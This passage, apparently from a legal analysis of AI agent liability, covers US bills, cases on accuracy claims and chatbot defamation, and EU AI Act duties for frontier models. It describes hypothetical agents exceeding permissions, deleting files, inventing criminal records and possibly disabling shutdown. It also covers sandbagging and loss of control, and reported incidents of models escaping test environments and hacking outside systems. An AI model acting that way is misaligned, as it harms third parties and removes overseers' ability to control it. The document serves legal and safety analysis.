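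Several American politicians now want to write rules for such cases. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, while experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go rogue. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts conflict over who will pay. If the government relies on lawsuits instead of regulation, safety policy will not address harms that liability law fails to cover.

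The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, stays closest to existing law. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, a claimant alleging a design defect would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly" unreasonable. This is essentially the *Restatement* rule, so it would favour claimants less than *Barker* does.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose information about their models. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that doctors and lawyers who use AI would stay liable to their patients and clients, and that the protection would not cover non-professional use. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project tentatively endorsed the bill but objected that a company could keep its specifications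 secret by accepting liability.

The proposals of autumn 2026 mostly go the other way:

- A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would impose a duty of care on AI companies, and would also override state AI laws.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents liable, in criminal as well as civil law, for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
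- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is probably the most ambitious proposal. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, released the text on 2 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". It would also create civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

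The liability clause focuses on the people for whom the argument for strict liability is strongest. It also avoids the question of what an open-ended agent is supposed to be good at, because liability depends on whether an action was unintended and whom it harmed. But a court would need a reference point for "unintended". If the firm tells the agent to reject weak applicants and the agent rejects someone because of a conviction it invented, the firm intended the agent to reject applicants but not to reject that one. A court would also have to decide whether the agent acts against the applicant when it writes a false sentence in a summary or only when it sends the rejection.

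The deleted folder would probably fall outside the clause because it belonged to the firm that bought the agent. The firm would then have to rely on its contract with the maker and on ordinary state law.

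## Accuracy claims, disclaimers and liability for false answers

The law seldom sets a numerical accuracy requirement for agents, but makers sometimes advertise an accuracy figure. If a maker advertises its agent as "99% accurate", an authority can check whether the claim is true and what evidence the maker had for it, without having to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate for office work. Marketing also affects whether an agent is high-risk and what buyers may expect of it, but under advertising law a false claim is itself a breach.

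### The figures that Pieces and Workado advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that drafts clinical notes and summarises patients' records. At least four large Texas hospitals used it, and it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same figure.

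In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might breach the state's consumer protection law. That law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). Pieces settled, and said the settlement was not financial (Healthcare Dive). It must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its rate.

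Disclosure is a stronger remedy than it may look, because a buyer can't interpret "one in 100,000" without knowing what Pieces counted. If the unit is a summary, 5.4 million summaries at that rate contain 54 severe errors. If the unit is a sentence and each summary has 20 sentences, the same summaries contain 1,080. The figure is also very hard to prove. Even if testers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 units to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. At ten minutes per unit, that would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

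The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had better evidence against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed the tool was over 98% accurate "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT, according to the FTC (2025). Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC's explanation, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, is that the underlying model had learned almost entirely from academic text. Workado had told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

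Under the final order of August 2025, Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detectors without "competent and reliable evidence", in the FTC's words. It must also keep its test data, accept monitoring and send its customers a letter that the FTC drafted, CyberScoop reports. Workado did not admit wrongdoing. What counts as reliable evidence for an AI product is still unsettled, but in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects it to include information about both testing and training.

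The Workado case is more useful for a general-purpose agent because the claim was misleading in being too broad. Even if the detector was right about 98% of academic essays, the claim was false for other kinds of text that customers might check. Poor results on one common kind of writing were enough for the FTC's case, so it did not need to define accuracy for every kind.

Neither settlement sets a minimum level of accuracy. Workado may keep selling a detector that is right 53% of the time if it stops claiming higher accuracy. A company can also protect itself by replacing its numbers with phrases such as "remarkably smart", which American law tends to tolerate as puffery, meaning boasts too vague to prove or disprove. Article 15 of the AI Act prevents this for high-risk systems by requiring providers to declare their accuracy levels.

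### An answer that a customer relied on

Advertising law deals with what a company claims about its product. Other rules apply when the product itself gives a false answer.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Its answer was that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the rule that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

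In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. A claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that a company must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, and that customers need not check one part of its website against another.

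Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal could not say what reasonable care would have involved. The tribunal also did not decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline from liability, because the airline relied on contract terms without producing them. Small claims decisions like this one don't bind the courts.

### An answer that nobody believed

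Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation (a false statement to someone else that damages a person's reputation). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint from an unrelated lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025).

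Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that the journalist also admitted not believing the summary.

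Walters also failed to prove fault. In American law, a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. The judge required evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false, and there was none. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman reads the ruling as implying that a company which takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with actual malice. That would be a generous rule for developers, since nearly all of them take some steps.

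*Walters* does not establish that warnings alone protect a company from liability, because the recipient doubted the answer and Walters had no evidence that anyone had believed it. A suit against Google by the solar company Wolf River Electric has facts much more favorable to the plaintiff. Its customers allegedly cancelled contracts after a Google search led them to believe, wrongly, that the company had settled a case with Minnesota's attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

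In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court declined to extend *Walters* to *Starbuck v. Google LLC* and refused to dismiss the case. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements about him, including that he was convicted of assault in 2001. Google sought dismissal partly because it warns users about accuracy, but Adams had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She added that a claimant in Delaware need not prove that a reader believed the statement.

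Starbuck also says he complained to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. If he proves it, Google will find it harder to argue that it had no way of knowing. But the judge had to assume that his allegations were true, and some look weak. His figure of 2.8 million people who received false statements comes from the chatbot itself. (Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).)

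### German orders against xAI and Google

German courts have been stricter, although the claimants there asked for less. In August 2025, the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, listed the campaign group Campact among organisations that depend heavily on state funding. Campact denied receiving any. Hamburg's regional court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding xAI to repeat the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

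The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on the account, even though an AI system had written them. Grok describes its answers as based on facts, which in the court's view leads users to give them particular weight. This is close to the opposite of *Walters*, because here the product's presentation made its answers more believable. The ruling is short, however, and xAI had offered no evidence that the statement was true.

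A fuller judgment followed on 28 May 2026. Two Munich publishing companies complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the German word for "scam" alongside the name of the publishers' online shop. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies. Its main source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

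In LG München I (2026), the regional court held Google directly responsible for the content of an overview. A search engine that lists links to other people's pages normally has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. But the court treated the overview as Google's own statement, because it organised and evaluated the material in new words and drew connections that none of the linked pages made. Google could also have compared the overview with those pages. The court added that there would be a gap in protection if Google were not responsible, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites for something those websites had never published.

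Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that someone who makes a statement is not usually excused because others could disprove it through further research. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the benefit Google claimed for it if everybody had to check every link.

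The court left open whether Google is answerable for a false overview from the moment it appears or has a duty to check only after a complaint. It did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained in February. Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW that Google planned to appeal.

### Why the outcomes differ

| Case | Who received the answer | What warned them | What the claimant wanted | Result |
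| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Moffatt* | The claimant, who bought flights because of it | A link to the correct rule | Money | Claimant won |
| *Walters* | A journalist who did not believe it | Repeated warnings | Money | OpenAI won |
| *Starbuck* | Google users, allegedly | Not yet known | Money | Undecided |
| Hamburg | Readers on X | Nothing that the court mentions | An order to stop | Claimant won |
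| Munich | Google users | Only links to sources | An order to stop | Claimants mostly won |

None of these companies avoided liability by arguing that the AI system, rather than the company, had made the statement. The German courts and the Canadian tribunal attributed the answers to the companies, and Google did not dispute, for the purposes of its Delaware motion, that an AI output can be defamatory.

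The remedy explains much of the difference between Georgia and Germany. Under German law, a court can order a company to stop making a false statement even if the company was not at fault. Walters sought damages, for which he had to prove fault. OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations therefore helped its defence, whereas similar efforts would not have defeated the Munich publishers' claim. This difference is defensible because an order to stop burdens a careful company much less than damages do. Such an order can still be difficult to obey. Google had changed the overview by the time of the hearing, but the court saw a continuing risk because nobody could rule out that the system would generate the old text again.

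Warnings have different effects in different kinds of claim. In defamation, a warning can change what a reasonable reader takes the words to mean. In negligent misrepresentation, it can make relying on them unreasonable. In both, the warning has to reach the person who reads the answer and decides what to do about it. In advertising law, small print generally cannot correct a headline it contradicts, so "99% accurate" followed by "check all results" is still a claim of 99% accuracy. Data protection law treats a warning as one reasonable step at most.

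### Warnings on an agent that acts

An agent removes that person if it emails rejections before the manager has read anything. If its maker displays "AI can make mistakes" on every screen, the maker could argue that the firm knew the risk and chose to let the agent work unsupervised. That argument is reasonable between two businesses. The firm could have kept the emails as drafts, and a contract might validly require it to bear the resulting losses.

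The warning is a much less convincing answer to everyone else. The rejected applicants never saw it. Even the manager may be unable to act on it, because the most harmful errors are the least likely to be noticed. If the manager reads only the 40 summaries on the shortlist, an applicant who misses the top 40 because a summary wrongly reports a conviction will have that summary among the 360 that nobody reads, and a warning to check the shortlist carefully would not help them.

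The reasoning in *Walters* also fits poorly here, because no sceptical reader sees the invented conviction before it affects the ranking. The Munich court's remark about usefulness applies more strongly, since people buy an agent largely to avoid doing the work themselves.

The lack of a reader could also defeat a defamation claim, because defamation requires that the statement reach somebody other than the person it is about. If the agent rejects the applicant and no human opens the summary, this requirement may not be met, even though the applicant has lost the job. The claim becomes possible if the agent sends the summary to a recruitment agency. Negligent misrepresentation doesn't fit either, because the applicant did not rely on the false statement. The applicant would do better with data protection law, or with an ordinary negligence claim where national law allows one for lost work.

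A specific warning can be more useful than a general one if it comes early enough. When the firm sets up the agent, the maker could explain that the agent sometimes invents criminal records and offer a setting that holds back every rejection until a person has read the summary. The firm could then make an informed choice, and if it switched the setting off, a court would have good reason to place more of the responsibility on it. The firm can't work out from "AI can make mistakes" which tasks to withhold or which permissions to remove.

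### Evidence for "99% accurate at any office task"

Now suppose the maker advertises the agent as "99% accurate at any office task". The firm that bought the agent could use this claim against the maker more easily than the applicant could, because the firm read it and may have relied on it. A 2006 EU directive on misleading advertising also protects business customers and lets courts and authorities require advertisers to prove their factual claims.

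The maker would first have to explain what the 99% measures, as Pieces had to. If it means that 99% of the agent's summaries contain no false statement, the firm should expect about four of its 400 summaries to contain one, and the chance that none do is less than 2%. If it means that 99% of shortlisting decisions are correct, an agent that shortlisted nobody would score 99% if only four of the 400 applicants were suitable.

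A tester can be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time if it attempts 299 randomly chosen tasks with no failures, or 1,000 with no more than four. But nobody can choose at random from "any office task", because no list of such tasks exists. The nearest substitute is probably a random sample of the tasks customers have given the agent, with independent experts marking the results and checking for side effects such as deleted files.

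That evidence could support a claim about past use, such as "99% of the jobs our customers gave it this spring". It would not support the word "any", which would give the claim the same fault as Workado's. Suppose 95% of those jobs are emails and meeting notes, of which the agent gets 99.9% right, and 5% are recruitment jobs, of which it gets 82% right. The agent is then right 99% of the time overall, but a customer who uses it for recruitment will see it fail almost one time in five.

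Most buyers would understand "at any office task" to mean that the figure holds for each task separately. The maker would then need at least 299 successful jobs for every task, or 8,970 for a list of thirty, and even that list would not cover every office task. To challenge the claim, an authority needs only one ordinary office task at which the agent clearly falls short. The shortlist in the running example is a promising place to look, because the agent got 24 of 400 decisions wrong and the advertisement allows for four. Those errors would justify a proper test of the task, since a single shortlist does not amount to one.

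The maker could defend a much narrower claim, such as that in March outside recruiters checked 1,000 summaries produced by the version now on sale and found false statements about the applicant in four of them. The maker would need to keep the test records, as Workado must, and repeat the test after replacing the model. The figure would be useful to a recruiter, but it wouldn't measure how often the agent deletes files or obeys hidden instructions.

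## Duties on the makers of the most capable models

The rules described so far apply to an agent only where there is something definite to assess, such as a listed use, a false statement, an injury or an advertised figure. Chapter V of the AI Act instead regulates general-purpose AI models whatever people use them for, so it is the only part of the Act written for technology without a fixed task. The chapter's strictest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and do not include a duty of accuracy.

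### Article 55

Under *Article 55* of the Act, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
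- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The experts who drafted the guidance on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have them. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

Under the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. An agent inventing a criminal conviction for one job applicant would not meet this definition, and even a very large number of such errors might not. Suppose employers use agents built on one model to summarise 40 million applications a year, and one summary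 in 400 contains a false conviction. That would affect 100,000 people a year, which is plausibly a significant effect on fundamental rights. But the provider could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because weaker models invent facts too.

These duties cover accuracy indirectly. The guidance lists a tendency to "hallucinate" and a "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of systemic risk. A provider therefore has to consider false statements if they could lead to much more serious harm, for example if engineers rely on the model to report faults in a power grid.

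Model makers have no general duty of robustness either. Article 55 mentions cybersecurity but not robustness, and it requires adversarial testing only to find and reduce systemic risks. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 applies to whole systems, while machine-learning research mostly studies the robustness of models. So even if a model ignores the hidden instructions on 99 of 100 test pages, the maker of the office agent still has to find out what happens on the hundredth when the model has permission to delete files.

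### The Code of Practice

On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to explain how to assess a systemic risk, which Article 55 does not do. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission describes it as voluntary. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

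Under this *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider first lists the risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and works out which of them are systemic. Whatever the result, it must also assess four specified risks:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents
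- loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A regulator can now ask companies about loss of control, which until recently was a subject mainly for AI safety researchers. The Commission named it among the systemic risks when enforcement began (Fortune, 2026). According to the chapter, its causes include misalignment with human intent, deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. An agent that deletes a folder without permission has gone beyond its instructions, but the manager can still switch it off. It would come much closer to loss of control if it disabled its off switch or copied itself to another computer to finish the job.

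For each risk, the provider writes scenarios in which the harm could happen and tests the model. The tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour, and they must match how people are likely to use the model. If the provider expects customers to build agents with the model, testers should give it tools and scaffolding comparable to theirs. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. Testers must also try to prevent "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could. The chapter suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations.

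Qualified outside evaluators must test the model as well as the provider's own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the provider has searched properly and found nobody suitable. After release, the provider must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 working days.

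The provider next estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and costs, or a word such as "moderate". The provider then compares the estimate with risk tiers it defined in advance. For the four specified risks, these tiers must be measurable, must refer to the model's capabilities, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

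The comparison has to include a safety margin. Suppose a provider decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of simulated attacks on company networks, and a new model completes 42%. Earlier models gained about ten points in the months after release, as customers built better tools around them. With a margin of ten points, the provider has to treat the new model as if it scored 52% and add the safeguards before release.

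If the provider finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise it must reduce them and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from sale. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and states when the justification would stop being valid.

In the same report, the provider must specify how it intends the model to behave, including which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. This specification is the closest equivalent in the Act to an intended purpose for a model without a specific use. It can apply to requests that nobody foresaw because it describes conduct instead of tasks.

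As with accuracy under Article 15, the provider largely decides what level is good enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that providers still decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose that these are their own decisions. The second objection seems too strong for companies that follow the Code, because they must justify their tiers in a document that the AI Office sees unredacted. But the public may not see those reasons, and two companies can set quite different tiers for the same danger.

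### Single outputs and slow drift

Another criticism is that this process suits single harmful outputs better than agents that fail gradually. A tester can ask for instructions to make a nerve agent and see whether the model supplies them. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the failures in Anthropic's vending machine trials instead built up over weeks of autonomous work. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. The same worry applies to the Code.

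Suppose the firm lets its agent look after its files for a month. In the first week, the manager allows it to archive old CVs. The agent later treats this as permission to archive anything nobody has opened recently. To save time, it gives itself access to more folders, and then to the backup system. Each step looks reasonable compared with the one before, but by the end of the month the manager can no longer undo what the agent does.

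Short tests would probably miss an agent that occasionally exceeds its permissions. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of starting to do so at each step, a 20-step test has only a 2% chance of catching it, while the chance that it happens during a 500-step job is 39%.

The best reply is that a provider can write a scenario covering this month and test it. The *Safety & Security Chapter* lists autonomous operation and long-term planning among the capabilities to consider, and requires enough computing power for "sufficiently long" test runs. Providers must also keep monitoring models after release. This reply seems right based on the text, and nothing in the chapter limits it to single outputs.

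The chapter sets no minimum length for a test, and providers choose the number and detail of the scenarios. A month of simulated office work costs much more than a thousand short questions, so a provider in a hurry has a reason to choose the questions. Even a thorough provider would be looking for systemic risks, so drift that wrecks one firm's files would concern it only as a sign that the same model might do similar damage at a power company.

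### What the agent's builder can ask of the model's provider

If the maker of the office agent bought its model from another company, Article 53 is probably more useful to it than Article 55. Article 53 covers all general-purpose models, though providers of openly available models without systemic risk are exempt from its documentation duties. The provider must give documentation to companies that build on its model, enabling them "to have a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to comply with their own duties under the Act. It must also keep the documentation up to date, which helps an agent's maker whose supplier keeps changing the model.

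The Act's minimum list of contents for this documentation is fairly general, but the duty to enable compliance arguably goes further. A warning that the model "may produce inaccurate information" hardly helps the maker of a high-risk office agent to declare the agent's accuracy or manage the risk that it invents convictions. The maker could work out what to test and which summaries to send to a human if the model's provider reported that the model added false facts to one CV summary in 400, mostly when the CV had gaps.

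The model's provider can reasonably reply that it may protect its trade secrets, although an error rate reveals little about how it trained the model. It may also never have tested the model on CVs. Article 53 requires it to explain the model's limitations, but doesn't clearly require it to look for limitations in every use a customer might think of. This probably means the provider has to pass on the relevant weaknesses it knows about, and the agent's maker has to do the testing for recruitment itself.

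The firm that bought the finished agent has no such right, because Article 53 gives it only to companies that intend to build a model into their own AI system. If the firm became a provider by turning a non-high-risk agent into a recruitment tool, it could argue that it now has the right, which would partly make up for the documents that the agent's maker may refuse to supply. But the argument is uncertain, because the firm has repurposed someone else's agent rather than built a model into a system of its own.

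### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The first test of its powers came from incidents that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had escaped test environments and broken into outside organisations' computer systems. Euronext quotes an official as saying that both companies told the Commission before the public found out.

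The Commission began by sending questions to more than 30 AI companies, Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

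In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies for more detail. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

None of these questions concerns accuracy. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, and the models may have been very good at the hacking being tested. The problem was that they hacked real organisations, and a benchmark that counted successful attacks would still have given them a high score.

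The Commission can request information from a provider under Article 91 of the Act. If the answers are inadequate, it can run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can also request corrective measures under Article 93, such as restricting or recalling the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales for breaking the rules or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. Uuk describes an open letter from campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that urges the EU to use all of these powers.

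On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The duty to report incidents is also unclear. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code gives signatories such as OpenAI five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. There may be no deadline if a model does something that nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider OpenAI's summer incident reportable but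 warn that future ones may not be. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation, so the company's own account may be the main evidence.

The companies' best defence is probably that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test. An unplanned escape is hard to describe as "testing in real-world conditions". OpenAI has also said that the model mainly responsible for its incident was an internal research model that it never released.

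However, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and this wording would mean little if nothing before release could count. The companies could reply that the duty begins only when a model goes on sale, and that the provider must then look back at how it was developed. This reply fits the exemption better, though it leaves the AI Office with little power over a dangerous model that a company keeps for internal use.

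The Commission may not need to win that argument, because both companies also sell models to which Article 55 does apply. Under the Code, a provider must take account of serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, and review its whole safety framework if those events suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. The Commission could therefore leave the escaped models aside and ask whether the companies' released models share the same weaknesses, and what the companies did once they knew.

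## What the legal tests imply for alignment evaluation

Most of the legal questions about an agent can't be answered without testing it. Developers already run alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its users and developers intend, within the limits they would accept. These tests could supply much of the evidence that regulators and courts need, but each legal rule needs a different kind of evidence.

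| Legal rule | What somebody has to show | Evidence an evaluator could produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate" and consistent level of accuracy and robustness | Success rates for each declared task, over repeated runs and after every update |
| GDPR, accuracy principle | Every reasonable step against false personal data | The rate of unsupported statements about people, with and without a source check |
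| EU Product Liability Directive | Less safety than the public is entitled to expect | How often the agent does things it should never do, and how much damage follows |
| American risk-utility test | A safer design at a reasonable cost | The same agent with and without a safeguard |
| Advertising law | A false or unsupported claim | Test records that match the wording of the advertisement |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | Long tests for behaviour such as resisting shutdown |

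### Twenty steps and eight runs

No single score can fill the right-hand column. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins a job. It would complete about 82% of 20-step jobs (0.99²⁰). Its maker could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy while nearly one job in five fails. To complete 99% of these jobs, the agent would have to get 99.95% of the steps right.

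Errors at different steps are seldom independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or build on it and get later steps wrong. Evaluators should therefore test whole tasks instead of multiplying the scores for single steps.

Repetition lowers the figure in a similar way. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task has only about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of completing it eight times in a row, but an almost 100% chance of completing it at least once in eight attempts. Researchers use both figures. The chance of at least one success is useful to somebody who can pick the best of eight drafts, while a firm that runs the agent every morning needs to know the chance that all eight runs succeed.

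The calculation changes if the 90% is an average over different tasks. An agent might always succeed at nine tasks and always fail at the tenth. The firm could then keep the tenth task for a human and rely on the agent for the rest, which it couldn't do if the failures were spread randomly across all ten.

On some benchmarks, good work also can't offset a serious breach. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published methodology of a firm that compares AI models, includes a set of 657 office-software tasks on which an agent gets no credit if it violates a guardrail. This is closer to how a court would treat the deleted folder, since a good shortlist doesn't excuse the deletion. But an agent that deletes a folder gets the same zero as one that does no damage but achieves none of its objectives, so an evaluator should also report violations separately.

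### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency and robustness formulas work for a single task, have built the most complete alternative to a single score, a set of twelve measures in four groups. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to mid-2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service.

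The researchers ran every task five times unchanged, then with five rewordings of the request. They made tools fail at random with 20% probability, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

| Group | What it measures | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and a similar cost | Outcomes vary in all models, and agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
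| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded requests | Most models cope well with faults and formats, but many still stumble over rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score | Confidence matches success better than it did, but on GAIA it is no better at picking out the failures |
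| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | The newest models break fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds are the commonest breach |

Models released over a 24-month period became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GAIA is the more open-ended benchmark, so this is discouraging for agents meant to do "any office task". But two benchmarks are a narrow sample, and newer models may do better.

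The result for rewording matters most for recruitment, because two managers will rarely phrase the same request the same way. Artificial Analysis now has an index that tests decisions about documents, including résumés, and separately checks whether those decisions stay the same when the options are reworded or reordered. A provider could run both kinds of test on the same applicants and give the results to an authority.

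The safety group's combined score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in 8% of its jobs scores 0.98, and so does an agent that commits a grave breach in 2%. If the minor breach is a misfiled document and the grave one is a deleted archive, product liability law will treat them very differently. The chance of a violation and its average severity are therefore more useful as evidence than the combined score.

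Rabanser and colleagues also discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Without those tasks, the agents looked more accurate and less overconfident. If a company relies on a benchmark in court, the other side's expert will probably check the answer key.

### Knowing when not to answer

The agent could have written that the CV did not mention any convictions instead of inventing one. An evaluator needs to measure how often a model is right and, separately, what it does when it can't give the right answer.

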